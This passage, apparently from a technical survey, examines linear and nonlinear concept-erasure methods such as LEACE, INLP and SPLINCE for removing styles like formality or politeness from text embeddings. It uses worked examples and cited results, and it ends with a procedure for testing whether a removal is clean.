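The size of the edit can affect a study's conclusions. Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing for 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than chance. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. The damage to word prediction was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the two methods led to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech.

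They also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. SAL, an earlier method that also guarantees linear guardedness but ignores correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions had no visible effect. Much of the damage under SAL therefore came from changes that weren't needed to remove the information, and a researcher who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much LLaMA depends on parts of speech.

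### A worked example: formal and polite

Even the smallest edit can damage another style. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, where e₁ is 1 for formal texts and 0 for informal ones, and e₂ is 1 for polite texts and 0 for impolite ones. Half the texts are formal, and 80% of the formal texts are polite, compared with 20% of the informal ones.

The centroid of the polite texts is (0.8, 1) and that of the impolite texts (0.2, 0), so δ = (0.6, 1). Each coordinate has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.15. With these values, the fraction in the LEACE formula is simply e₂ − 0.5. Removing politeness therefore changes the coordinates to

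e₁′ = e₁ − 0.6(e₂ − 0.5) and e₂′ = 0.5.

| Texts | Share of all texts | e₁ before | e₁ after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, polite | 40% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Formal, impolite | 10% | 1 | 1.3 |
| Informal, polite | 10% | 0 | −0.3 |
| Informal, impolite | 40% | 0 | 0.3 |

After LEACE, the polite texts average 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.5, and so do the impolite ones, as the method guarantees. But LEACE has changed a coordinate that originally recorded only formality. Formal texts now average 0.82 and informal texts 0.18, so the gap in formality has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

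Information about politeness also remains. Among formal texts, the polite ones are at 0.7 and the impolite ones at 1.3, so anyone who knows that a text is formal can tell from its value whether it is polite. A nonlinear probe can detect politeness without information about formality, because each of the four groups has its own value.

A linear rule that calls every text above 0.5 polite is still right for 80% of the texts. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns convex losses rather than accuracy. The correct answers lie 0.2 from the threshold, while the wrong ones are a quarter as common but lie 0.8 away. Under a loss that penalises confident mistakes, the two balance exactly, so logistic regression would give e₁′ no weight. Researchers who report that linear probes have fallen to chance should therefore state how they trained and scored the probes.

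Setting e₂ to 0.5 for every text and leaving e₁ alone has the opposite effects. The gap in formality stays at 1, and polite and impolite texts of equal formality become indistinguishable. But a probe can still predict politeness from formality with 80% accuracy, so INLP would continue. Its first round would remove e₂ and its second would remove e₁, leaving nothing of the embedding.

Removing e₂ alone is the better edit for finding out what the encoder records about politeness beyond formality. Preventing linear probes from predicting politeness at all requires an edit that also removes some information about formality.

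The choice of fitting data matters as much as the formula. If half of the formal texts and half of the informal texts used to fit LEACE are polite, δ becomes (0, 1) and LEACE removes only e₂. Kumar and colleagues similarly recommend pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted property. The synthetic paraphrases used to train StyleDistance come close to this, but there are only 100 pairs per style. LEACE guarantees equal means only on the texts used to fit it, and 200 sentences are few for an embedding with 768 dimensions.

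### Why one removal cannot satisfy both demands

The conflict in the example is general. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of linear guardedness. Global guardedness means that the target's classes have equal centroids over all texts. Within-group guardedness means that they have equal centroids among formal texts and, separately, among informal ones. The paper proves that if the target is associated with another property, here formality, no embedding can have both kinds of guardedness and still keep a linear signal for that other property.

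The proof follows from splitting a covariance into parts. Let *q* be the share of formal texts, μ₁ and μ₀ the centroids of formal and informal texts, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares of polite texts in each group. Let *c*₁ and *c*₀ be the covariances between the embedding and politeness within each group. The covariance over all texts is then

(1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Global guardedness requires this sum to be zero. If politeness is more common in formal texts and the two centroids still differ, the last term is not zero, so *c*₀ or *c*₁ must be nonzero to cancel it. In the worked example, the last term for e₁′ is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.096. LEACE cancels it by creating an opposite covariance of −0.096 within each group.

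The damage to formality is also uneven. After LEACE, formal polite texts are only 0.4 from informal impolite ones, while the rarer formal impolite texts are 1.6 from informal polite ones. So the most common texts, in which formality goes with politeness and informality with impoliteness, become the hardest to tell apart.

He and colleagues measured how much information survives LEACE in practice, using photographs of faces, four image encoders, and 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They report AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it, which is 0.5 by chance. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, while nonlinear ones averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

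These figures come from image embeddings, so we can't infer from them how much of a style would survive in a text encoder. But a small neural network still reached 85% accuracy after INLP, which shows that a lot of nonlinear information can remain in word embeddings too.

Linear guardedness can fail to protect a property even if all later classifiers are linear. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) give an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. Clusters in opposite quadrants share a label, so the two labels can have equal means, and a linear probe then learns nothing about the label. But a linear classifier with four classes can identify the quadrant, which determines the label. A linear classifier that sorts sentences into many styles could likewise reveal a style that a researcher has removed.

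### Three ways to change the trade-off

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second condition to LEACE. The method, now called SPLINCE, removes all covariance with the target but leaves the covariance with one chosen property unchanged. It uses the projection that changes the embeddings least while satisfying both conditions. In the worked example, SPLINCE stretches what remains after LEACE by a factor of 1/0.64, which restores the gap in formality to 1. This also stretches the gap between polite and impolite formal texts from 0.6 to 0.94 on the first coordinate.

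SPLINCE deletes the same directions as LEACE and differs only in how it maps what remains. Holstege and colleagues prove that if a researcher then trains a new linear classifier without regularization, its predictions will be the same after either method. The difference matters when nothing is retrained, as when a researcher compares embeddings by distance. SPLINCE may therefore suit style encoders, but He and colleagues' theorem still applies to it, because it enforces global guardedness and is designed to keep the other property's signal.

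He and colleagues instead give up global guardedness. Their task-conditional LEACE removes the covariance with the target within each group but keeps the association between groups. In the worked example, it leaves e₁ unchanged and replaces e₂ with the share of polite texts at the text's level of formality, 0.8 or 0.2. The result contains no information about politeness beyond what formality already implies.

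They tested it on chest X-rays, where the target was a chest tube and the property to preserve was a collapsed lung, the condition such tubes treat. The two are strongly associated. Each figure below is an AUROC for embeddings from a model trained on chest X-rays:

| Embeddings | Collapsed lung, linear classifier | Chest tube, among X-rays with the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.870 |
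| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.771 |
| Task-conditional LEACE | 0.865 | 0.767 |

The second column shows the result for the stronger of a linear and a nonlinear classifier. Task-conditional LEACE removed as much within-group information as LEACE and damaged the diagnosis about a quarter as much. Neither method removed most of the information about the tube that the classifiers could detect. On the face photographs, where most attributes are weakly associated, the advantage appeared mainly in the most strongly associated third of pairs. The planned test over all pairs was not significant.

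Nonlinear erasure aims for more than equal means. LEOPARD, which Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) describe in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, looks for an orthogonal projection after which the two groups have the same distribution. It compares the groups with a similarity function *k*(*x*, *y*) that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The measure of difference is

average k within group 1 + average k within group 2 − 2 × average k between the groups.

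This measure is zero only if the distributions are identical. Training adjusts the projection to make the measure small, and the researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep. A variant first applies an orthogonal version of LEACE to remove the strong linear signals.

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD on dialect in tweets, with embeddings from an encoder fine-tuned to recognise sentiment. Nonlinear probes gave these accuracies, in percent:

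| Method | Dialect (chance is 50) | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| LEOPARD, 15 dimensions kept | 56.8 | 67.4 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, 15 dimensions kept | 57.2 | 70.2 |
| FaRM | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| KRaM | 53.7 | 73.9 |

LEOPARD removed most of the dialect signal, but performance on sentiment fell by 6 to 8 points. The older methods FaRM and KRaM removed more of the signal and reduced sentiment performance less. They transform the embeddings with a neural network, whereas LEOPARD can only delete dimensions, and dialect seems to occupy many of them. A projection like LEOPARD's is easier to interpret as an ablation, because it leaves the remaining subspace unchanged. A neural network can rearrange the entire embedding, so a later change in some other style may come from the rearrangement.

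Nonlinear erasure doesn't avoid the conflict either. He et al. prove that if an embedding is fully independent of the target but still informative about an associated property, it must carry some information about the target within groups defined by that property. In the worked example, only the projection that deletes everything gives polite and impolite texts identical distributions.

### Removing source and language from document embeddings

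*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that linear removal can be useful in text encoders. Fan and colleagues wanted to group and find documents by content, but the embeddings also reflected each document's source and language. They fitted LEACE to labels for source or language and tested it on ten encoders.

The main measure was Recall@1, the share of documents whose counterpart from the other source or language came first in the search results. Some of the results were:

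| Documents | Property removed | Encoder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries, German and Italian | language | multilingual E5-large | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| Swiss court summaries, German and Italian | language | MiniLM | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Swiss court summaries, French and Italian | language | multilingual E5-large | 0.831 | 0.983 |
| US Supreme Court summaries, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | source | multilingual E5-base | 0.188 | 0.341 |
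| US Supreme Court summaries, LexisNexis and Oyez | source | GIST-large | 0.787 | 0.834 |

Recall@1 rose for every encoder on all the Swiss and US court data. The gain in the first row came from removing a single dimension, which is all LEACE removes when there are two languages. The Italian counterparts must already have been close to the German summaries in the other dimensions, but the difference in language hid this. MiniLM gained little because it is not a multilingual encoder, and removing a direction can't make it represent Italian text well.

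Clustering improved too. When Fan and colleagues used the encoder GIST-small to group congressional bills and newspaper articles, the share of documents that belonged to their cluster's main topic rose from 38% to 55%.

To check whether the erasers removed anything else, they applied erasers fitted on two of these collections to unrelated tests of legal search, news search and sentence similarity. Average performance did not fall for either of the two encoders they tried. This is good evidence that the removals did no broad damage to content, although removing one dimension out of several hundred might have little effect on general tests even if that dimension contained something useful.

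The conditions were favourable in two respects. First, the court data contained the same kinds of cases in every language, so language was almost unrelated to content and He and colleagues' conflict hardly arose. Second, language and source accounted for much of the distance between documents. The gain in Recall@1 was larger where a single direction explained more of the variation in the embeddings (a correlation of 0.79). Removing a subtle style that contributes little to distances would improve Recall@1 less.

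The tests also measured whether search improved, which can happen without removing all the language information. A nonlinear probe might still identify the language of an edited embedding, and the search results would be just as good.

Fan and colleagues report one clear failure, in which removing the source from pairs of English news articles did not improve search. The articles came from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful each, which left too few examples to fit the directions. The same problem would affect anyone trying to remove the individual styles of many authors from a small collection.

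## Why removing one style disturbs others

Removing formality from an embedding can also change how polite the text seems, for several reasons. Formal and polite wording may occur together in the language. The encoder may have learned from texts in which style correlated with topic. It may also represent the two styles along overlapping directions, or encode formality in several places at once. Better data or a better projection can fix some of these problems, but where styles overlap in the language itself, any method that removes one will also affect the other.

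### Styles that go together in use

Kang and Hovy (2021), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, measured which styles occur together in a million tweets. They trained one classifier on datasets for 15 styles, including politeness, humour, and the writer's age and education. They then used it to score every tweet on 53 labels, such as "polite" or "happy", and correlated the scores. Polite tweets tended to be happy, and humorous tweets tended to be excited. Formal language correlated with a master's degree, and informal language with a high-school education.

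They looked more closely at politeness and sentiment. Besides correlating the two in tweets, they steered the language model GPT-2 toward both at once and had people rate, from 1 to 5, how well the output showed the requested styles:

| Combination | Correlation in tweets | Rating of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and positive | 0.58 | 3.11 |
| Impolite and negative | 0.63 | 2.89 |
| Impolite and positive | 0.21 | 2.45 |
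| Polite and negative | 0.17 | 2.52 |

Rude praise and courteous complaints are rarer in the tweets, and GPT-2 also produced less convincing examples of them.

The exact sizes of the correlations are doubtful. Kang and Hovy report a correlation of 0.58 between tweets' "polite" and "positive" scores, and 0.17 between "polite" and "negative". If each tweet's positive and negative scores added up to 1, the second correlation would be −0.58, so evidently they don't. The gap between the two correlations is more informative than either number alone.

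Because a single classifier made all the predictions, its mistakes could also create correlations. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 65.9 on the original test sets but 40.7 on 500 texts that crowd workers labelled for all 15 styles. The crowd workers' labels showed similar tendencies, but 500 texts were too few for statistical significance.

In *TyDIP*, a study of politeness in many languages, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) used a politeness classifier to score informal sentences from Yahoo Answers and formal rewrites with the same content. The formal version scored higher in 68% of the English pairs and in 70% to 73% of the French, Italian and Portuguese pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. However, the scores came from a classifier rather than from people, and the classifier was trained on requests between Wikipedia editors, which are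 quite different from Yahoo answers.

The effect is usually small. In about 80% of the pairs, both versions got the same label, polite or impolite. A classifier trained to recognise formality identified polite English requests with 55.7% accuracy, barely better than the 53.7% from always giving the more common answer. Formal wording seems to make a message slightly more polite, while most of the difference between polite and impolite messages comes from their content. But a direction fitted on informal sentences and their formal rewrites will probably still contain some politeness, even though the two sentences in each pair have the same content.

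Similar side effects occur without vector editing. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that prompting a chatbot for one style, such as conciseness, also shifted others, such as how expert its answers seemed. A badly fitted direction can't explain this, because prompting doesn't use one. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), some models controlled formality almost perfectly on its own but less well when they also had to control assertiveness. Qwen-14B and Gemma-12B consistently did better than Llama, so at least some of the interference depends on the model rather than on language itself.

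### Removing formality but keeping contractions

Politeness and positive sentiment are separate properties that often occur together. Formality and contractions are more closely related, because avoiding contractions is part of what makes a text formal. In one of Srinivasan and Choi's examples, the formal rewrite drops "Hey", expands "I'm" and "I'll", and replaces "NYC" with "New York City". An ablation that had to preserve all of these differences would have little formality left to remove.

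Suppose an embedding has a coordinate that counts contractions, and formal texts have fewer of them on average. The centroids of formal and informal texts then differ along that coordinate, so by the theorem behind LEACE, it is impossible to hide formality from every linear probe without changing the contraction count. This would be true even of a perfect encoder with unlimited training data.

A researcher can coherently pursue a narrower goal by comparing formal and informal texts with the same number of contractions and the same amount of slang, then removing whatever still distinguishes them, such as sentence structure or choice of verbs. This is the within-group guardedness of He and colleagues, with groups defined by contractions and slang. The researcher should then describe the result as removing formality *beyond* contractions and slang. If the goal is to remove formality as a whole,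 a change in contractions is part of the intended effect and shouldn't count as collateral change.

Balanced data help when two styles merely tend to occur together. Rude praise exists, so a researcher can collect enough of it to fit a politeness direction that doesn't include sentiment. But on ordinary tweets, a probe could still use sentiment to guess politeness after the removal, and preventing this would change sentiment too, as in the worked example for LEACE. No method can remove the association from ordinary writing, because it comes from how people use language.

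### Training data that tie style to topic

Kang and Hovy's politeness classifier was trained on text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. When they used it to steer GPT-2, the output contained technical terms such as "OpenCV" and "bugs". Politeness doesn't require these words, so the association comes from the training data. Training text encoders on author labels creates the same problem, because it rewards them for using any topic that helps identify a writer.

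Correlations between style and content in the training data can affect which directions an encoder learns. If nearly all the formal texts in the data are about jobs, a single direction for "formal text about a job" serves the training objective about as well as separate directions for formality and jobs. Removing that single direction removes job-related content along with formality.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how strongly a classifier relies on such cues. They trained RoBERTa to recognise which of two English Bible translations a passage came from and varied how many passages the translations had in common. Their measure of overlap is

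α = 1 − I(C; S)/H(S),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation and I(C; S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the passage is known. At α = 0, every passage appears in only one translation, so the content gives away the answer. At α = 1, every passage appears in both, so only the wording can help. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Overlap in training | Test with the same overlap | Test with full overlap |
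|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9 | 55.3 |
| 0.2 | 94.7 | 65.4 |
| 0.4 | 91.5 | 75.5 |
| 0.6 | 89.5 | 81.8 |
| 0.8 | 87.8 | 86.7 |
| 1 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

The classifier that scores best under its own training conditions performs close to chance once content is no longer a useful cue. Even at an overlap of 0.6, accuracy falls by almost eight points.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the classifier's internal vectors still identified the passage. They fitted linear maps to match each passage to the same passage in another translation. The matches were correct more than 70% of the time after training with no overlap, but less than 10% after training with full overlap. The classifiers lost this content information gradually during training, since they all started from the same pretrained model, which represents content well.

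This is strong evidence that better data can remove most of the confusion between style and topic, at least for a pair of Bible translations. Topics in ordinary text are harder to balance. The overlap measure treats two passages as either identical or completely different, but a post about trout and one about salmon share some content.

Results on STEB, a benchmark by Rivera Soto and colleagues, suggest that encoders trained on author labels have this weakness. One of its tasks, order alignment, includes STEL and STEL-or-Content as special cases. LUAR and STAR, which were both trained on author labels, score between 20 and 24 on it, about the same as RoBERTa without any style training (21). StyleDistance, which was trained on synthetic paraphrases, scores 44. But when the task is to find other texts by the same author, the best version of LUAR scores 78 and StyleDistance scores 50. LUAR may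 be using topic here, but it may also have learned habits that aren't among StyleDistance's 40 features.

*Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models of 2,669 Reddit users could still identify them in communities absent from the training data. The right author was among the top eight candidates 68.4% of the time, compared with 75.1% when training and test posts came from the same communities. Most of the signal therefore remains when the community changes. The drop isn't necessarily due to topic, because people also adapt their style to a new audience. The test can also miss some reliance on topic, because changing the community doesn't always change the topic. An angler, for example, may post in several fishing communities.

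### An encoder for style and an encoder for content

Another approach is to give style and content separate vectors. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a text and rebuild it. One encoder produces a style vector, another produces a content vector, and a language model rebuilds the text from both.

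The same language model also acts as a discriminator. It uses the style vectors of two texts to predict whether they share an author, and the content vectors to predict whether they share a topic. It also generates a written explanation of its answers. The 132,000 training pairs include texts by one author on different topics and texts by different authors on similar topics, so topic is a poor predictor of authorship.

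Man and colleagues tested the style vector by using it to find authors in five collections, from board game reviews to posts about literature. Separating style from content clearly helped. The right author was among the top eight candidates 72.2% of the time, compared with 66.0% for separate encoders without a discriminator and 58.3% for a single encoder for both style and content.

It is less clear how completely the two vectors are separated. Writing *d* for the text and z_s and z_c for its style and content vectors, the model assumes

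q(z_s, z_c | d) = q(z_s | d) · q(z_c | d).

For a given text, the random noise in one vector is independent of the noise in the other, but both vectors can still encode that the text is about board games. Training penalises each vector for carrying more information than it needs, which discourages this duplication but doesn't rule it out. A direct test would be to train a probe to predict the topic from the style vector. Better author search isn't enough to show that the topic has been removed, because a style vector can improve at finding authors and still contain a lot of information about topic.

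When training data tie style to topic, the side effects of an ablation are mainly changes in content. Some information about the style can also remain, because a probe can predict the style from whatever topic information is left. Using parallel texts both to train the encoder and to fit the direction to remove should fix most of this. They can't fix cases like sarcasm, where changing the style also changes the meaning.

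### Directions that are not at right angles

Even if two styles are unrelated in the language and in the data, an encoder may represent them along overlapping directions. Let **u** be the direction in which an embedding moves when a text becomes more formal, and **v** the direction in which it moves when the text becomes more polite. Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5. For example:

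u = (1, 0) and v = (0.5, 0.866).

Projecting out **u** sets the first coordinate to zero, so a change in politeness now moves the embedding by v′ = (0, 0.866). A probe that measures politeness along **v** now gives v·v′ = 0.866² = 0.75. The ablation has removed a quarter of the politeness signal, even though formality and politeness are unrelated in this example.

If two style directions have a cosine of *c*, removing one leaves 1 − c² of the other's signal. Small overlaps hardly matter, since 99% of the signal remains at a cosine of 0.1, but only 19% remains at 0.9.

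Small overlaps add up when an ablation removes many directions. If the removed directions are perpendicular to one another, the fraction of signal left along another direction is 1 minus the sum of its squared cosines with them. Removing a hundred directions with a cosine of 0.05 each would leave 0.75. In Belrose and colleagues' experiment, INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing that many random dimensions would leave an average of 0.53 of the signal along any other direction.

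Removing a different direction can protect politeness, but it doesn't fully remove formality. Let **w** = (0.866, −0.5), which is perpendicular to **v**. A probe with these weights detects formality and ignores politeness. Projecting out **w** leaves **v** unchanged but turns **u** into (0.25, 0.433), which is 0.5**v**. Formal texts now look half a step more polite than informal ones, so the politeness direction still contains information about formality.

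A third edit avoids both problems. It uses **w** to measure how formal a text is and then subtracts that amount along **u**:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·u) u.

| Edit | Formality signal left | Politeness signal left |
|---|---|---|
| Project out **u** | none | 0.75 |
| Project out **w** | 0.5, along **v** | 1 |
| Measure with **w**, subtract along **u** | none | 1 |

This edit is an oblique projection. LEACE finds exactly it if formality and politeness vary independently in its fitting data and nothing else varies in these two dimensions. A better method can therefore largely solve the problem of overlapping directions, unlike the overlap between formality and contractions.

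The solution works less well as the directions get closer. The formula divides by w·u, which is 0.87 here but only 0.31 if the cosine between **u** and **v** is 0.95. Any noise along **w** would then be more than tripled in the edited embedding. A 768-dimensional embedding can also separate at most 768 properties this way, because it has at most 768 linearly independent directions. Forty styles would easily fit, but they share the space with everything the encoder records about content.

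Some of the overlap may come from the labels rather than the encoder. In the formal-and-polite example for LEACE, the fitted politeness direction had a cosine of 0.51 with the formality coordinate only because polite texts were more often formal. The synthetic style pairs make it easy to check an encoder for overlap by computing the difference between the two centroids of each pair, then the cosines between these differences.

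Single coordinates of an embedding are unlikely to represent separate styles. Yadav and colleagues fitted a model of each author's writing that treats the coordinates as independent. For all six style embeddings they tried, the model worked much better after principal component analysis, which rotates the axes so that the coordinates are no longer correlated. The rotation leaves the angles between directions unchanged, so the improvement is evidence about the coordinates but not about how much one style direction overlaps another. Even right angles between directions don't guarantee a clean removal inside a language model, since Mueller and colleagues found latents that were nearly separate but still unselective.

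### The same information in several places

An ablation can also fail because it removes only one of several records of a style. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, compared encoders that had the same pretrained model, training texts and loss but scored the similarity of two texts differently. One averages a text's token vectors and compares the averages. Another uses late interaction, which finds the closest match in the second text for each token of the first and adds up the similarities:

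score(a, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ),

where hᵢ is a token vector of text *a* and hⱼ one of text *p*.

This difference alone raised the share of sought texts that appeared in the top 20 results from 12.1% with averaging to 48.5% with late interaction. Kulumba and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict features such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of function words. The probes worked about equally well in all the encoders and at every layer. For average word length, the best probe explained between 57.5% and 58.0% of the variance in each encoder, including E5, which had never been trained to recognise authors. The encoders therefore all represent these features but differ in how they use them.

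Kulumba and colleagues used patching to find out where the encoders form the signal that identifies an author. They took an anchor text, a second text by the same author and a third by someone else. They ran the encoder on the third text, replaced its vectors at one layer with those of the second, and then ran the remaining layers. If this restored the correct ranking, they concluded that the signal had already formed at that layer. The share of correct rankings first exceeded 75% at layer 10 with averaging and at layer 16 with late interaction.

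They explain the difference by how training updates the tokens. Averaging gives every token an equal share of each update, so the encoder has to spread the author's signal over the whole text early. Late interaction updates only the tokens that most closely match another token, so the encoder can keep refining individual tokens until later.

The contrast between the two scoring methods is interesting, but the layer numbers may not be reliable. The experiment used 148 sets of three texts and one pretrained model, and its description doesn't match its results. Each transformer layer uses only the vectors from the layer below, so replacing all of them with the second text's vectors should make the rest of the computation identical to that for the second text. If the score uses only the last layer, patching at any layer, even the first, should then restore the ranking. But Kulumba and colleagues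 report rankings near or below chance for many early layers, so they may have replaced only some of the vectors.

The probes do not show whether the layers hold independent copies of the punctuation information. Each layer passes most of its information to the next, so punctuation may be readable at layers 5 and 15 because both carry the same copy. If so, deleting it at layer 5 might also remove it from later layers, unless they can rebuild it from other cues.

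Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Insights*, found that layers aren't interchangeable. They trained a version of LUAR that compares texts separately at each layer and adds up the similarities. Layer 3 represented syntax best and layer 4 morphology, the structure of words. They then left out one layer at a time. In the version trained on fan fiction, leaving out an early layer made the encoder worse at recognising authors on Reddit and Amazon but better on fan fiction, where the late layers mattered more. This encoder had a separate loss for every layer, which may have encouraged the layers to specialise. Also, Kulumba and colleagues probed mostly simple features, which may be easy to read from any layer.

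If separately trained encoders learned the same features, that would be a different kind of redundancy. Yadav and colleagues compared six style embeddings, including LUAR and StyleDistance, by reducing each to 96 dimensions and calculating how much variance each dimension explained. They found that the resulting profiles were highly correlated and concluded that the embeddings capture overlapping stylistic information.

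Similar profiles are weak evidence that the encoders share features. Each profile is a list of numbers that starts high and falls, and any two such lists tend to correlate. Two embeddings could have identical profiles even if one varied mainly with sarcasm and the other mainly with punctuation. Predicting one embedding from another, text by text, would be a better test. Shared features wouldn't make it harder to remove a style from one encoder, though they would matter to someone who wanted to hide an author's style from all six.

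When a researcher edits a finished embedding, only copies of the style information within that embedding matter, such as the record of emoji use in all eight of iBERT's senses. Their main effect is that some information about the style remains after an ablation. LEACE can remove every linearly readable copy at once. If the encoder averages token vectors to produce the embedding, projecting a direction out of the embedding has the same effect as projecting it out of every token vector. An encoder with late interaction has no single embedding, so the researcher must edit each token vector.

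Some redundancy comes from the text itself. People who make a sentence more formal often change its capitals, punctuation and contractions together, so an encoder that records all three accurately also records formality three times. Removing formality from all three places also alters what the encoder records about capitals and punctuation.

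## How to test whether a removal is clean

After a clean removal, no probe can detect the target style, while the other styles and the content are as easy to detect as before. Distances to a fixed centroid, which Anand and colleagues measured for iBERT, can't establish either point. The following procedure tests both on any style encoder, whether the component is a sense vector, a latent or a fitted direction:

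1. Collect pairs of sentences with the same content that differ in one style. Do this for the target and for several other styles.
2. Divide the pairs into three parts, one for choosing the component, one for training probes and one for testing.
3. Remove the component from all embeddings, including those of sentences without the target style.
4. Train new probes for the target, both linear and nonlinear.
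5. Train new probes for every non-target style, and check whether sentences still resemble their own paraphrases.
6. Repeat the test with random components of equal size, and with the component's mean in place of zero.
7. Test the target again among sentences that share a correlated style.

Each step has precedents, mostly in research on language models and images.

### Choosing on some sentences, testing on others

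Parallel sentences keep the component from picking up topic and other differences between two groups of texts. The data also needs to be split, because LEACE always brings linear probes to chance on the data it was fitted on, so a test on that data can't fail. He and colleagues fitted LEACE on one group of people, trained their main probes on a second and tested them on a third.

Both sentences of a paraphrase pair must go into the same part of the train/test split. Otherwise, a test sentence's paraphrase could be in the training data with the opposite label. After a successful removal, that paraphrase may well be the test sentence's nearest neighbour, so a probe that copies the nearest neighbour's label would score far below 50%.

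Small test sets are a bigger practical problem. Patel and colleagues provide 100 pairs per style. Testing on 20 of them means 40 sentences, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points. Cross-validation, which tests every pair once, reduces the margin to about 7 points. Fitting the direction also requires enough sentences. The squared gap that LEACE leaves between the class centroids in new data grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples, as He and colleagues show. With 768 dimensions and 80 sentences, this ratio is almost 10, so a removal may fail only because there was too little data to fit the direction.

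A fair test of StyleDistance or iBERT needs new pairs, because both encoders learned from most of these.

### New probes for the target

A probe trained before the removal may rely on only one of several copies of the information, so its failure afterward doesn't show that the other copies are gone.

An existing test, targeted probe perturbation, doesn't detect such copies. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) train one linear probe per class of text, delete the latents that contribute most to one probe, and measure how much accuracy each probe loses. They do not retrain the probes. They choose the latents for their effect on one probe, so a drop in that probe's accuracy is to be expected. The test does show whether existing classifiers for the targeted class would stop working and whether those for other classes would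 keep working.

Researchers should use several kinds of new probe, because the strongest kind can differ between datasets. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a nonlinear removal method with three kinds. On one dataset, where always guessing the more common answer would be right 50.1% of the time, a neural network recovered the removed property with 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine with 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%. On another dataset, the neural network did best. Researchers should pick the strongest probe on validation sentences, because picking it on the test sentences would favour a probe that scored well there by chance.

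Even a probe with nothing to detect will rarely score exactly 50%. A researcher can measure how much its score varies by chance by shuffling the labels and retraining it many times. He et al. used shuffled labels to set their detection threshold, which was 0.523 for the face photographs and 0.578 for the much smaller set of chest X-rays, with chance at 0.5 for both.

### Other styles and content

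For each non-target style, the researcher removes the component from examples of both values and checks whether they can still be told apart. If the target is sarcasm, for example, the researcher removes the sarcasm component from both formal and informal sentences, then trains a new formality probe.

A probe may do as well as before even if the ablation has moved formal and informal sentences much closer together. Since people mostly use style encoders to compare distances, it makes sense to also run STEL tasks for each style.

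A non-target probe may get worse because the removal deleted information about the non-target style, or because the probe had used the target as a cue. To distinguish these causes, the researcher can supply the target's correct labels, as in amnesic probing. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did this for dependency labels, BERT's word prediction accuracy reached 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only 87% after INLP.

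A test of whether a removal preserves content should compare the similarity of paraphrases with that of unrelated sentences. For example, if a removal raises the average cosine similarity of paraphrases from 0.80 to 0.95 and that of unrelated sentences from 0.40 to 0.94, paraphrases are more similar than before but hard to tell from unrelated sentences. Counting how often a sentence's nearest neighbour is its own paraphrase avoids this problem.

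The paraphrases should differ in a style other than the one being removed, because removing sarcasm is supposed to bring a sarcastic sentence closer to its sincere paraphrase. If an encoder captures so little content that it rarely finds the paraphrase even before the removal, this test can't reveal much damage.

### Random components and mean ablation

Removing the same number of random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did, may be too weak a control. A random direction in 768 dimensions accounts for about 0.13% of the variance on average. If the fitted direction accounts for 5%, it would take about 38 random directions to remove as much. It is therefore best to use two controls, one that matches the number of directions and one that matches the size of the change. The obvious controls for iBERT are the other seven senses, and for an SAE, latents that are active about as often and as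 strongly as the one removed.

The test needs many random removals for comparison, because their effects may vary widely. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that keeping just three random directions of an embedding could match the accuracy of the full embedding or fall far below it. With 99 random removals, a chosen component that was no different from the random ones would have a 1% chance of having the largest effect.

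The researcher should also choose the control component the same way as the original one. The best of 12,288 latents may look specific to sarcasm only because there were so many candidates. For a fair control, the researcher would shuffle the sarcasm labels, pick the best latent for the shuffled labels, and remove it.

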